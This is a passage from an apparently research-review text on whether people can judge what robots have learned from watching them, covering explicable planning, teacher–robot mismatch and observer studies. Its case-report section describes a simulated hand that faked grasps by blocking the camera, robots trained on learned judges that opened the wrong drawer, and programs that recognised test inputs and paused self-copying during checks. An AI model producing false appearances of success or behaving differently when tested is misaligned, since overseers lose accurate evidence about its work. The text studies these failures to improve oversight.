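The setting was a mock rescue mission in a damaged building. The robot inside knew which corridors had become blocked and which had opened up, while the commander outside had an old map. In the first study, 22 people played the robot and explained its routes by marking changes on the commander's map. Those who could write as much as they liked mostly listed every difference between the maps. When the researchers asked for as little as possible, most people gave the shortest list that still fully explained the route.

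In the second study, 27 people played the commander. They looked at routes on 12 maps and decided whether each route was the best available or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. People who asked for an explanation usually then judged the route correctly.

The study also shows how much conforming can raise a route's cost. The robot's best routes had an average cost of 5.5, and the shortest explanations for them contained 2.5 corrections. Compromise routes had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction. Routes that fully matched the old map needed no corrections but had a cost of 16, almost three times that of the best routes.

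Even then, people asked for an explanation about a third of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the view in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) that behaviour fitting a person's expectations should need no further explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute the requests to the game's scoring, which rewarded caution, and to the fact that people are not perfect route planners. The second reason also matters outside the game, because the formula assumes that a person expects the optimal plan in their own model, which they may never have worked out.

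Every route in the second study was passable, and the robot's map was always the correct one. The results therefore show that people can use a list of true corrections to evaluate a plan, but not whether they would notice if the robot's own map were wrong.

Robots also need a way to decide when to explain. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) describes a simple one. For each action, the robot stores a list of actions that people would expect to come next, and it offers an explanation whenever its next action isn't on the list.

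When a robot repeats the same job every day, a third remedy is to change the room. In the restaurant example, Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues considered putting up barriers between the tables, so that customers could see there was no way through and would expect the longer route. With the costs they chose, the barriers weren't worth adding for one delivery to each customer, but they were for ten. As an extreme case, they mention a robot locked in a cage where it can't move, which would be perfectly explicable but unable to serve anyone.

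### Expectations that change partway through

So far the person's expectations have stayed fixed, but someone who has seen a robot lift a cup and a plate together will be less surprised the next time. Once the two-armed plan is among the plans they expect, its state-sequence distance drops from 0.83 to 0, although the robot has not changed.

*Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (Hanni and Zhang, 2021) models how this happens during a single plan. The observer assigns probabilities to several possible models of the robot and, as in the model of reaching, considers less efficient plans less likely. When the robot acts, the observer gives more probability to the models in which that action would be a sensible first step. A plan's score is the average of how expected each action was when it came. An action that would have surprised the observer at the start can therefore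 be expected by the third step.

They tested this with 60 people recruited online, who followed a taxi's schedule as it picked up four guests, one after another. Guests who were further away paid double. The researchers told participants that it was early morning, which suggested light traffic, and that the taxi had traffic information they didn't. The traffic was heavy. Each person saw one of three schedules and, after every pick-up, reported what they thought the traffic was like.

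| Schedule | Payoff to the taxi | What people came to believe about traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Most profitable | 5.2 | Mixed answers |
| Closest to initial expectations | −2.4 | Light (false) |
| Allowing for changing expectations | 4.2 | Heavy (true) |

In the schedule that people expected most, the taxi collected all the distant guests and lost money, and viewers came away with a false belief. In the third schedule, the taxi collected a distant guest and then three nearby ones, and from this change people correctly inferred that the roads were busy. Only 20 people saw each schedule, and the researchers had told them in advance that traffic might explain the taxi's choices. A teacher watching a robot skip a step rarely gets such a hint.

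Surprise may also fade simply because people have seen the odd behaviour many times. Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues assumed that each repetition bothers an observer 0.9 times as much as the one before, so ten repetitions add up to about 6.5 times the original surprise instead of ten. They chose 0.9 for their simulations and didn't test it on people. If surprise does fade roughly like this, a teacher who is no longer surprised by a robot hasn't necessarily learned why it behaves as it does.

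### Which model is wrong?

The distance compares the robot's model with the person's, not either model with the world. A large distance means that the two models differ, but it doesn't show which one is wrong. A surprising plan is therefore not enough to show that the robot has misunderstood the task.

In two examples from Kulkarni and colleagues, a plan is far from what people expect, but for different reasons. In the first, a self-driving car alarms its passenger by changing lanes sharply. The movement may be perfectly safe, because the car senses and steers better than the passenger assumes, so the passenger's model is probably at fault. In the second, the delivery robot carries a drink and an electronic device on the same tray because one trip is more efficient than two, and observers rate it lower. Here the robot's model is probably at fault, because the cup could tip over and ruin the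 device, and a single trip is the most efficient plan only if the model leaves out that risk.

To find out, someone has to compare the disputed belief with the facts. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built this into a robot arm mounted on a wheelchair. If a user asks why the arm can't open a drawer, a language model searches the robot's records for the reason and might answer that the robot believes the drawer is already open. The user can look and reply that the drawer is closed, and the system then corrects its record. The dispute may also be about whether the robot knows a kind of object, has spotted a particular one or can perform an action. Sometimes there is no disagreement, and the user has merely assumed that the robot can't do something.

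In 40 test episodes, each run three times, the explanations were always correct when the problem was an object the robot hadn't registered, and correct 79% of the time when a condition for an action was missing. Many of these errors came from odd names in the robot's records. A kitchen cabinet was stored under its IKEA product name, and the language model sometimes mistook it for a bag. Accuracy rose to 92% once the researchers supplied a small dictionary. A similar system that had the camera image but not the robot's records did considerably worse, which suggests that plausible guesses from the scene are less reliable than explanations based on those records.

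Besch and colleagues haven't yet tested the system with users, and they leave mismatched goals for future work, which is a serious gap for a teacher. One sentence can correct a robot that wrongly thinks the drawer is open, but a robot that reaches for the leftmost cup because it has learned the wrong rule may have no false beliefs about the scene. These methods also need a robot that keeps explicit records of objects and conditions, which vision-language-action models don't do.

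The teacher can also be wrong about what the robot learned. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, asked 150 people to teach a virtual robot the rules of a puzzle similar to Sudoku. On each turn, participants showed it three tokens and wrote down what they meant to teach, but the robot learned only from the tokens. If somebody wanted to teach it about large tokens but showed it three small ones, it learned "small". The researchers scored the mismatch on each turn as 1 minus the share of newly learned concepts that the teacher had intended, so this turn would score 1, the maximum.

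One group received feedback based on this score. A second group was told only whether the robot had learned something, so the person in the example would have received positive feedback. A third group got no feedback from the scoring system. On average, the three groups' robots scored 10.5, 9.5 and 8.9 out of 13. The difference between the first two groups was only just significant, and the second did not do significantly better than the third. People in the first group taught better but did not feel they understood how the robot learned any better. When asked whether they had a correct mental model of how it learned, all three groups averaged between 2.0 and 2.3 on a five-point scale. Richter and colleagues suggest that the first group did better because they received less praise for turns that had taught the robot something unintended.

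How much a surprising plan should worry a teacher depends on how often robots that have understood the task also make surprising plans. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all robots have misunderstood their task and that 60% of their plans are surprising. If robots that have understood mostly copy their teachers, perhaps only 20% of their plans are surprising, and a surprise raises the probability of misunderstanding from 50% to 75%. But if training rewards speed, as in the laundry-folding system described earlier, robots that have understood may also find unfamiliar methods, say in 50% of their plans. A surprise then raises the probability only to about 55%, which is still a reason to check the robot's work but not much of a reason to conclude that it has failed.

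An expected plan is also weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. With the same invented numbers, a plan that doesn't surprise the teacher lowers the probability of misunderstanding from 50% to 33% in the first case and to about 44% in the second. In the red-cup lessons it shouldn't change the teacher's estimate, because the plan's distance is 0 on all three measures whichever rule the robot has learned.

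Engineers can weaken the evidence further by making closeness to the expected plan part of what the robot optimises. The robot may then choose that plan partly because people expect it. The taxi that drove across town for distant guests in heavy traffic was following such a plan, and the people watching it had no reason to suspect anything was wrong.

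## Case reports: false successes and strange solutions that worked

A robot can learn to look successful without any engineer designing it to. If training rewards people's approval, the robot learns whatever earns it, and sometimes appearing to succeed is enough. In the best-known case, a simulated robot hand seemed to pick up objects that it wasn't holding.

Researchers mostly pass such cases on as stories. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 of them from across AI and lists the source of each. Sixteen are new accounts, and the rest come from publications, interviews and online posts. The stories include behaviour that looked right but was wrong, as well as behaviour that looked wrong but did what the researchers had asked for.

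### The hand in front of the camera

Dharna and colleagues trace the robot hand to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced a training method for tasks that are easier to judge than to define. A simulated robot starts by moving at random. From time to time, a person sees two short video clips of its behaviour and picks the one that comes closer to the goal. Software then finds the reward function that best fits the person's choices so far, and the robot trains on it. As the robot improves, the person compares new clips, mainly pairs where the software's prediction of the better clip is uncertain.

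In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 choices made by a person. The robot's reward came from software that used such choices to estimate what people would prefer. Making the choices took less than an hour, while the robot practised for the equivalent of 70 hours. The judges weren't experts, and the method needed their feedback on less than 1% of the robot's interactions with its surroundings.

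In another task, the robot had to grasp objects while the judges watched from only one viewpoint. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object. The hand then covered the object much as it would in a real grasp, and the judges had little information about the distance between the two.

OpenAI doesn't describe how this behaviour developed, but the training cycle suggests an explanation. Judges who can't tell a real grasp from an apparent one will choose between them roughly at random, and will prefer either to an obviously empty hand. The reward function that best fits those choices gives both kinds of grasp about the same score. Moving the hand into the line of sight takes much less fine control than closing the fingers around an object, so the robot was likely to find the apparent grasp first. It would then have gained nothing by learning the real one. The judges may have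 described the picture accurately, but their approval still trained the robot to produce it.

OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth. The learning method didn't have to change. Once real and apparent grasps looked different, the judges could prefer the real ones, and the reward could reflect that preference. The announcement doesn't say how often the hand only appeared to grasp the object, before or after the change, or how many judges mistook this for a real grasp.

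In retelling the story, Dharna and colleagues write at one point that a person judged the hand in real time, whereas OpenAI describes people comparing recorded clips. Training strengthened the movements that scored well, and these happened to include one that blocked the view. The robot didn't need any notion of a judge or a camera to learn this, though both accounts describe it as trickery.

### How training for approval changes the evidence

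This kind of selection makes a teacher's approval less informative. Suppose a teacher approves every real success and also the one failure in ten that looks right. If the robot succeeds half the time, the probability that an approved attempt is a real success is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%.

Now suppose the robot trains on this teacher's approval until nine in ten of its remaining failures look right. If it still succeeds half the time, the probability that an approved attempt succeeded drops to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.45), or about 53%, even though the teacher is watching as carefully as before and applying the same standards. In practice, training would probably also make the robot succeed more often, which would raise the probability, but nobody can tell by how much from the approvals alone.

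Automated judges can also miss defects that are hidden from view. *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines AI systems that generate videos of robots at work. General-purpose scoring programs gave high marks to some clips in which blur, shadows or an obstruction hid physical defects, including one that scored 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality. These are selected examples, and the scores changed little during training, so they show that the scoring programs can miss defects, but not necessarily that the video systems learned to hide them.

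Li and colleagues instead built a judge that describes what happens in a clip before it receives the task instruction, which makes it less likely to mistake what should have happened for what did. If an essential part of the task is out of sight, the judge gives no credit, but it doesn't count this as proof of failure. A human teacher could do both.

### Walking without feet

The opposite kind of case, a strange solution that worked, comes from the six-legged robot in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014). The researchers used an algorithm that collects many different solutions instead of a single best one, in this case gaits that differed in how much each foot touched the ground. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of stories, the team thought a gait with no foot contact was impossible, but the algorithm found one. When they watched the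 video, they saw that the robot had flipped over and was walking on its elbows.

Dharna and colleagues report a similar case from Sumeet Batra and colleagues, who were collecting gaits for a simulated humanoid. This test usually ends an attempt once the robot's torso drops below a certain height, because simulating a fallen robot wastes computing time and makes learning harder. Batra's team removed the rule to see what would happen. The robot immediately fell over and learned to push itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet barely touching the ground.

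Someone who came across either robot would probably think it had broken down. But both teams wanted a variety of gaits, and each got one it had believed impossible. A team that wanted a humanoid to carry coffee through an office would have rejected the second gait at once. The height rule was there to make training efficient, but it also required the robot to stay upright as it walked, which nobody had needed to state.

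Sometimes the behaviour looks wrong because the goal was badly stated. In 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could travel over land, and scored them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, and some turned somersaults to get further. Krcah later bred creatures to jump. He scored them by how far the block that started lowest ended up from the ground, and some creatures scored nearly ten times higher than the rest. When he watched them, he saw creatures with a heavy head on a long pole. They kicked off and fell head first, which swung the foot, the block being scored, high into the air.

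Krcah's score suggested a spectacular jump, but he saw a fall when he watched the behaviour. The picture of the robot hand misled the judges, although the positions stored in the simulator could have shown that the hand wasn't holding anything. Watching a robot can therefore expose a misleading score, but only if the view shows the part of the behaviour that matters.

In one case in *AI Finds A Way*, it took specialist knowledge to see what was wrong. Martin Riedmiller described the case, which involved a learned controller for a tokamak, in a 2023 podcast interview. A tokamak is a fusion machine that holds hot, electrically charged gas in place with magnets. The controller kept the gas stable for two seconds, which amazed the physicists. A visitor to the laboratory would have seen the gas held steady and had no reason to object, but the controller had used magnetic coils meant for another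 purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists feared that something would break and asked the team not to use the method again. The team removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it successfully.

### When is a shortcut valid?

A shortcut is valid if the teacher would still accept it after learning everything that happened, including side effects, and would accept it in the other situations they care about. It doesn't have to resemble the plan the teacher expected. For example, loading unrinsed plates into the dishwasher is valid unless the plates come out dirty whenever somebody has cooked eggs.

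The test includes requirements that the teacher never stated, so the fusion controller fails it even though nobody had told the controller to spare the machine. Under such a test, teachers could reject any unfamiliar solution and claim afterwards that it broke an unstated rule. They should therefore be able to name what the solution damages or where it would fail. The physicists could point to the strain on the machine, but disliking the elbow gait only because it looks ridiculous doesn't show that it is invalid.

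The teacher's viewpoint doesn't affect whether a shortcut is valid, but it can prevent the teacher from finding out. The robot that walks on its elbows moves forward whichever side you look from. If the judges had seen the apparent grasp from the side, they would have seen that the robot was not grasping anything.

It also matters whether the robot was trained to win the judge's approval. If it was, the judge needs some evidence that the training did not use, such as a second camera angle or a test in a changed scene. Such training can still work. The method that produced the apparent grasp also produced a real backflip in simulation, which OpenAI thought more elegant than one trained on a reward function that its researchers had spent two hours writing.

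That evidence also loses its value if people use the results to choose which behaviour to keep. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes an experiment by Ofria with small self-copying computer programs. He tested every mutant in isolation and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop copying themselves during the test, so they passed and then copied themselves faster outside it. A teacher who keeps retraining a robot until it passes the side-camera check may end up with a hand that merely looks right from two angles.

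### What the stories leave out

Dharna and colleagues publicly asked for stories of AI surprising its creators, especially through behaviour that could seem unsafe. A robot hand that learned to grasp properly would not have interested them. An apparent grasp that fooled everyone couldn't have been included either, because nobody would have known it was false.

The published case reports could look much the same whether researchers notice nine out of ten false successes or one out of ten. Most of the people in these reports had also built the system or worked closely with it, and they could look up scores or rerun an attempt. Someone teaching a robot at home may only be able to watch what it does.

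An evolutionary algorithm produced the elbow gait and reinforcement learning produced the hip gait, so surprises like these aren't limited to one training method. Dharna and colleagues go further and conclude that creativity and even mischief are the rule for AI systems. To show that, they would also have to count the training runs in which nothing surprising happened.

### Counting the wrong drawers

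Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, did count such cases, but with automated judges instead of people. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers. The main judge, a neural network called Robometer, received the instruction and eight frames from each attempt, and estimated the probability that the robot had succeeded. The researchers rewarded the robot according to this estimate. For comparison, they ran other training runs that started from the same robot but used a true reward, which the simulator calculated from how much of the task the robot had completed.

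The researchers sorted every attempt into one of three outcomes, using drawer positions that the judge never saw. An attempt was a success if the robot opened the middle drawer by at least 54 millimetres. It was a wrong-object failure if the robot didn't do that but pulled the partly open upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out. All remaining attempts counted as other failures. Before this training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

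The researchers trained five robots with Robometer, five with the true reward and three with a second automated judge, RoboReward-8B. They then tested each robot on the same 512 simulated attempts. The table gives the average changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Training reward | Successes | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 (6.8 to 13.6) | +10.9 (7.3 to 14.5) |
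| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 (1.2 to 10.6) | +11.6 (8.0 to 15.4) |
| True reward | +13.9 (9.5 to 18.3) | +1.6 (−2.0 to 5.2) |

Training with Robometer produced 9.2 points more wrong-drawer failures than training with the true reward (interval 5.4 to 13.0). After the researchers added three more training runs for each reward, the difference was 8.3 points (interval 5.0 to 11.6). The starting robot, drawers and training procedure were the same, so the difference very probably comes from the reward.

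Robometer didn't prefer the wrong drawer. On average, it gave successes 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61. But the average over all attempts was only 0.32, because most failures achieved very little. Training makes high-scoring outcomes more common at the expense of low-scoring ones. In the simplified model that Luo and colleagues use, each attempt's probability changes as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

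The smaller β is, the more strongly training favours high scores and the further the robot can move from its original behaviour. A rough calculation sets β to 0.5 and gives every attempt the average score for its outcome, which is about 0.18 for the other failures. Successes then rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, while other failures fall from 69% to 47%. In the experiment, successes reached about 27% and wrong-drawer failures 25%. Wrong-drawer failures can become more common as long as they score better than the failures they replace, just as the apparent grasp only had to look better than an empty hand.

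The usual checks don't reveal the problem. Given a random success and a random failure, Robometer scores the success higher about 85% of the time. When the failure is opening the wrong drawer, this drops to 54%, barely better than chance. The overall figure is much higher because about five in six failures did not involve opening the wrong drawer. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. Its scores reflected whether a drawer had opened, but not whether it was the one named in the instruction.

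The effect also appeared on a real robot arm, though the estimate is much less precise. For each reward, three robots trained in simulation made 40 real attempts apiece. Those trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer 24.2% of the time, compared with 10.0% for those trained with the true reward. The difference is 14.2 percentage points, with an interval from 4.2 to 25.0.

The nine-point figure is not a general rate for robots either. In a second simulated task, the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. Training with Robometer raised the rate of stacking the wrong cube from 20% to 69% in one arrangement of the cubes, and eliminated the error in two others. Luo and colleagues had predicted all three results before training by comparing Robometer's scores for the robot's early attempts.

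Their remedy resembles OpenAI's white lines, because both change the images used to judge the robot. After each simulated attempt, the software puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, and Robometer scores new images of the scene. If the robot has opened only the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer in its starting position, and the attempt receives little reward. With this reward, wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points, close to the result for the true reward, and successes rose by 14.1 points.

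Where there is no simulator, Luo and colleagues suggest that a person could watch videos of the robot's early attempts and label the wrong-object failures by hand. People can probably do this well for drawers, since the video shows which one moved, but the researchers did not test their accuracy. The teacher would also have to look closely at the failures, because someone who followed only the success rate would have seen it rise from 17% to 27% and concluded that the training was working.

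## Observation studies: what people infer from watching a robot learn

Unlike most of the researchers in the case reports, an ordinary observer has only the robot's movements to go on. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied what people infer from these movements by asking participants to imagine they were teaching a robot, without letting them intervene. When people can intervene, their help changes what the robot does next, making it hard to tell what they would have understood from watching alone.

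### From first attempts to success

The researchers began by interviewing nine people, five of whom had some experience of reinforcement learning, or learning from reward. The participants watched a small animated figure learn to cross a frozen lake without falling through holes in the ice. They thought aloud while the researchers asked what was going on in the figure's "brain" and why it acted as it did. Participants who saw the whole learning process in six short clips made about three times as many remarks as those who saw it in two long videos.

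Four themes came up repeatedly, and the researchers used them to design a larger online study with 34 people. The examples below come from that second study.

| Theme | What people described | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | What the robot is trying to achieve | Finding the dirt and cleaning it up |
| Knowledge | What it has found out about the task or the room | Knowing that it should clean before leaving |
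| Decision making | How it chooses its next move | Repeating moves that worked before |
| Learning mechanisms | How experience changes it | Trial and error |

The second study used two simulated robots. One had to clean two patches of dirt and reach the exit of a room without breaking any vases. The other, a robot arm, had to push a box of medicine across a table to where a patient could reach it. The researchers trained each robot until it had succeeded five times in a row and saved copies of its policy along the way. They filmed the robot running each copy and cut each film into an early, a middle and a late clip.

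Before showing the clips, the researchers explained each robot's task and rewards. After each clip, participants estimated how far the robot had learned the task, as a percentage. They also rated how relevant each theme was and answered open questions about it. The teaching suggestions in *Teaching is a Process*, described earlier, come from the same round of data collection.

Participants rated all four themes as relevant at every stage. Remarks that a robot lacked knowledge, or was still exploring its surroundings, had almost disappeared by the late clips. Estimates of progress rose for both robots. Participants thought the cleaning robot was learning faster early on, but later they thought the arm was. The rewards the two robots earned followed the same pattern.

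Participants were probably responding to what they saw, because the order of the two robots reversed. Assuming that robots improve with practice would explain the rising estimates but not the reversal. However, Hilpert and colleagues show the match in a graph and report no statistical test of it.

Even a perfect match would be weak evidence that people can verify what a robot has learned. The participants already knew the goal and the reward, so they only had to compare the behaviour with a description. Both robots eventually succeeded, so participants would always have been right to say that the robot in the late clip had learned its task. The researchers included no robot that looked successful but had learned a different task. A robot that had learned to take the leftmost cup rather than the red one would probably have scored highly in such a study, as long as the red cup stayed on the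 left.

### Goals that the reward left out

One interviewee thought the figure on the ice wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible". In the second study, participants also said the arm wanted to deliver the medicine safely. Neither reward included safety. The arm's reward depended on distance and on whether the box arrived.

These participants' inference was reasonable. Falling through the ice ends the attempt, so the figure can earn its reward only by avoiding the holes. Its behaviour therefore fits a wish to be safe and the reward for reaching the exit equally well. The difference would show only where carelessness carries no penalty. If a cleaning robot could knock over a vase and carry on, a teacher who believed that it valued safety would expect it to go round the vase, but a robot rewarded only for reaching the exit would take the shorter route.

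People also credited the robots with more knowledge than they had. The cleaning robot learned by a method called tabular Q-learning, which stores a score for every move from every square. After each move, the robot updates the score:

new score = old score + α × (reward + γ × best score from the next square − old score)

Here α sets how much a single experience changes the score, and γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A trained robot chooses the move with the highest score. In the standard version of the ice task, which the researchers adapted for the cleaning robot, the program's only input is the number of the square it is on, so it cannot detect a hole or a vase. If somebody moved a vase, the robot would keep avoiding the old square and might hit the vase in its new place.

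One participant said of the cleaning robot that "it has learned what furniture is", which is very likely false. An interviewee who said the figure had memorised which tiles to avoid was much closer to the truth. Hilpert and colleagues sorted such statements by theme but did not mark them as right or wrong, so the study gives no error rate.

Experts can make the same kind of mistake. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, watched a program play the video game Pong and concluded that it was luring its opponent to the bottom of the screen before hitting the ball to the top. They then blurred small regions of the picture and measured how much each blur changed the program's choice of move. As it lined up its winning shot, the program responded mainly to its own paddle and hardly at all to the ball. The ball and the opponent moved in a completely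 predictable way, so the program had learned a precise series of moves that beat this opponent. Greydanus and colleagues say they could not have discovered this by watching it play.

### Rating progress or quality

Observers' reports also depend on the question they are asked. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) asked some people how much of a task a robot had completed, from 0 to 100, and asked others for a general quality score on the same scale. In their first online study, with 40 people and three simple tasks, the two kinds of rating did not differ significantly in the time or effort they took.

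In a second online study, 36 people watched five recordings of a robot making tea, with half giving each kind of rating. These are the average ratings at the end of each recording:

| What the robot did | Progress | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Made no mistakes | 91.5 | 95.1 |
| Dropped the cup onto the table instead of placing it carefully | 89.0 | 62.7 |
| Failed to pick up the stirrer and stirred without it | 61.3 | 23.1 |
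| Stirred without the stirrer, then went back for it | 94.1 | 82.0 |
| Dropped the cup at the beginning and failed the task | 23.4 | 91.0 |

Progress ratings stayed nearly flat while the robot stirred with an empty gripper, which was harmless but useless. After it fetched the stirrer, they rose to about the same level as for the perfect performance. Quality scores dropped sharply after mistakes, even ones that made no difference to the tea. But they were high at the end of the last recording, although the robot had completed only one of the six parts of the task. Raters seem to have scored its latest movements, which went well. A teacher who rewards a robot one movement at a time could easily do the same.

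Average progress ratings correlated closely with the researchers' own count of completed steps (0.90 to 0.98). An individual teacher would be less reliable, because the ratings had an average standard deviation of about 16 points in each of the four flawed recordings.

Yu and colleagues also set up a robot arm in the lobby of a university building and asked 40 passers-by to use it to put a topping on ice cream. Each person steered the arm with a game controller and then rated a replay of their own attempt. Thirty-four succeeded, though their movements were far from efficient. Fourteen shook the jar slightly to test the grip, and 17 poured out a little first to check their aim. One person's progress rating fell when they returned the arm to its starting position and began again.

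In the ratings the researchers analysed, every failed attempt ended with a progress score below 90, while successful ones averaged 98.8. But the raters had just controlled the arm themselves, so they knew what they had been trying to make it do. The online recordings were expert demonstrations too, so none of the three studies asked people to judge a policy a robot had learned.

The researchers suggest, but haven't tested, that progress ratings could expose a robot that earns rewards without doing its job, such as one that keeps scattering dirt to clean it up again. This should work if the rater can see where the dirt comes from. It would not have helped with the simulated hand that blocked the camera's view, because the apparent grasp looked like progress.

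### Successful robots that seem less competent

Robots that learn by exploring may do things unrelated to their current task. *Making Robot Behaviors Automatically Transparent* (Walker, 2025), a University of Washington dissertation, examines how people interpret this behaviour. It includes three experiments that Walker and colleagues first published in 2020.

The experiments start from a model of a robot that checks what is inside boxes. The robot receives one reward for delivering the information someone asked for, another for looking into a box it hasn't checked, and a penalty for each step. If delivering earns more than looking and the step penalty is very small, the robot goes straight to the requested box. If looking earns more, it checks all the boxes first.

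Walker staged behaviour that resembles exploration with a small wheeled robot and showed people the videos. In each video, a man asked the robot what was in one box, and the robot told him. In some versions, it also checked another box on the way. The robot did not learn anything, so the experiments measure how people react to the appearance of exploration.

In the first experiment, with 72 people, the robot that went straight to the requested box scored 4.30 out of 5 for competence. Versions with a detour completed the same task but scored between 3.46 and 3.67. People rated these versions as more curious, but some thought the robot was distracted or faulty. One participant wasn't sure which box's contents it had reported, which is reasonable because the video never showed what was in the boxes.

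A second group of 72 saw a version in which the man next asked for the box that the robot had already checked. The robot's competence score was 3.79, compared with 3.56 when the detour had no obvious use. Only the man's next request differed between the two versions. In another version the robot inspected a rubbish bin, but only 13 of the 72 people mentioned it when they described the video.

In the third experiment, with 120 people, the robot sometimes gave a reason for its detour. When it said it thought the information would be useful, its competence rating rose from 3.42 to 3.76, still well below the 4.36 for the robot that made no detour. Competence ratings are a poor substitute for a test of task understanding because they fell when a successful robot did something unnecessary, as the quality scores for tea-making did.

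### The nearest existing tests

Two video game experiments come closer to measuring whether observers can tell learners apart. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), researchers trained two programs to play Space Invaders, one of which could not see its own ship. Their average scores were almost the same. Sixty people watched each program clear the screen of enemies and said which one they thought was faulty.

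Thirty-six participants chose the faulty program, 19 chose the sound one and five couldn't tell. Nobody correctly identified the ship as the thing the faulty program couldn't detect, although there were only four options. If participants had guessed at random, about seven or eight would have got both answers right, so they apparently thought the ship was an unlikely answer.

The 60% who chose correctly are not a general estimate of people's ability. The researchers had rejected flaws that were easy to see, such as blindness to half the screen, which made the program play only in the other half. Everyone judged the same two programs. The faulty program had a perception problem but had the same goal as the sound one, a high score.

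Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested directly whether people could identify a program's goal. They trained four programs to play Ms. Pacman for different rewards: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, staying alive, or losing a life as fast as possible. A hundred people saw positions from the game, each with one of four types of explanation, and picked the program's goal from those four, so guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

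The most successful explanation was a video of what the program had done in a similar position during training. People who saw it were right 53% of the time, compared with 22.5% to 34.9% for the other types of explanation. Goals that lead to similar play are hard to tell apart, and even with the videos, people often thought the program that ate dots was after pills and ghosts.

Confidence was only a limited guide to accuracy. "Very confident" answers were right 60% of the time with the videos, but only 21% of the time with a written description of the program's next move, which is slightly worse than guessing.

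### The missing experiment

Neither game experiment shows whether a teacher could tell a robot that has learned the intended task from one that gets the right result in the lessons by following a different rule. The test outlined earlier, in which one robot has learned "red" and another "leftmost", would show this.

Researchers could train some robots with the red cup in many positions and others with it only on the left. They should train several robots of each kind, because observers might tell a single pair apart by an irrelevant quirk. The misleading cue could also be the background or lighting instead of the cup's position, since policies may rely on those as well, according to *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026).

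A real bookshelf task in *CUPID* (2025) could supply another pair of policies. The robot has to pull a book out horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lies on top of it. In the demonstrations, each movement usually appeared with a particular background colour. A policy trained on a more balanced selection of demonstrations succeeded 84% of the time. Researchers could compare it with one trained on the original selection, after checking that the second policy chose its movement by the background colour.

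*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows how to make such a check. It uses "distinguishing levels", test scenes in which the intended goal and the substitute goal call for different behaviour, and checks that poor results don't come from a lack of skill. In the cup experiment, both kinds of robot should succeed equally often in the original arrangement. After someone moves the red cup, the lookalike should still reach the leftmost cup easily. If it fumbles, observers may notice its clumsiness, and the experiment would then provide little evidence of whether they can recognise a wrong goal.

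Participants would know the intended task but not how many of the robots had learned it. If someone who has watched a robot only in the original arrangement predicts that it will take the wrong cup in the new one, that counts as flagging it. The score could be:

discrimination = share of lookalikes flagged − share of sound robots flagged

A participant who flags every robot scores 0 (1 − 1), as does one who flags none (0 − 0). Someone who flags 70% of the lookalikes and 60% of the sound robots scores only 0.1 (0.7 − 0.6).

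The experiment should also vary how strange the behaviour looks. Half the robots of each kind could work as people expect, while the other half take shortcuts, do several things at once or move very fast. Suppose participants flag 80% of the strange robots and 20% of the ordinary ones, whatever the robots have learned. With this even split, they flag half the lookalikes and half the sound robots, and correctly score 0. But if 80% of the lookalikes and only 20% of the sound robots were strange, the same people would flag 68% of the lookalikes and 32% of the sound robots, and would score 0.36 even though they were responding only to strangeness.

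A second group should watch the same robots in the new arrangement before predicting what the robots will do in a third. If this group does well while the first scores close to 0, the original arrangement probably didn't give observers enough evidence. If both groups do badly, people are missing evidence in the behaviour they watched, and choosing better scenes won't be enough to solve the problem.

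## Fast and simultaneous actions: what observers can follow

A robot that learns by imitation usually copies its teacher's pace as well as the movements, and people work slowly when they control a robot remotely. *SPEEDTUNING* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of cutting a piece of tape and sticking it to a box, which takes more than 15 seconds by remote control on a popular two-armed robot but less than five by hand. In 2025 and 2026, engineers published several ways to make robots work faster than their demonstrations.

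A faster robot gives observers less time to see what it is doing. Its speed also affects what they believe about it, sometimes without good reason.

### How a robot outpaces its teacher

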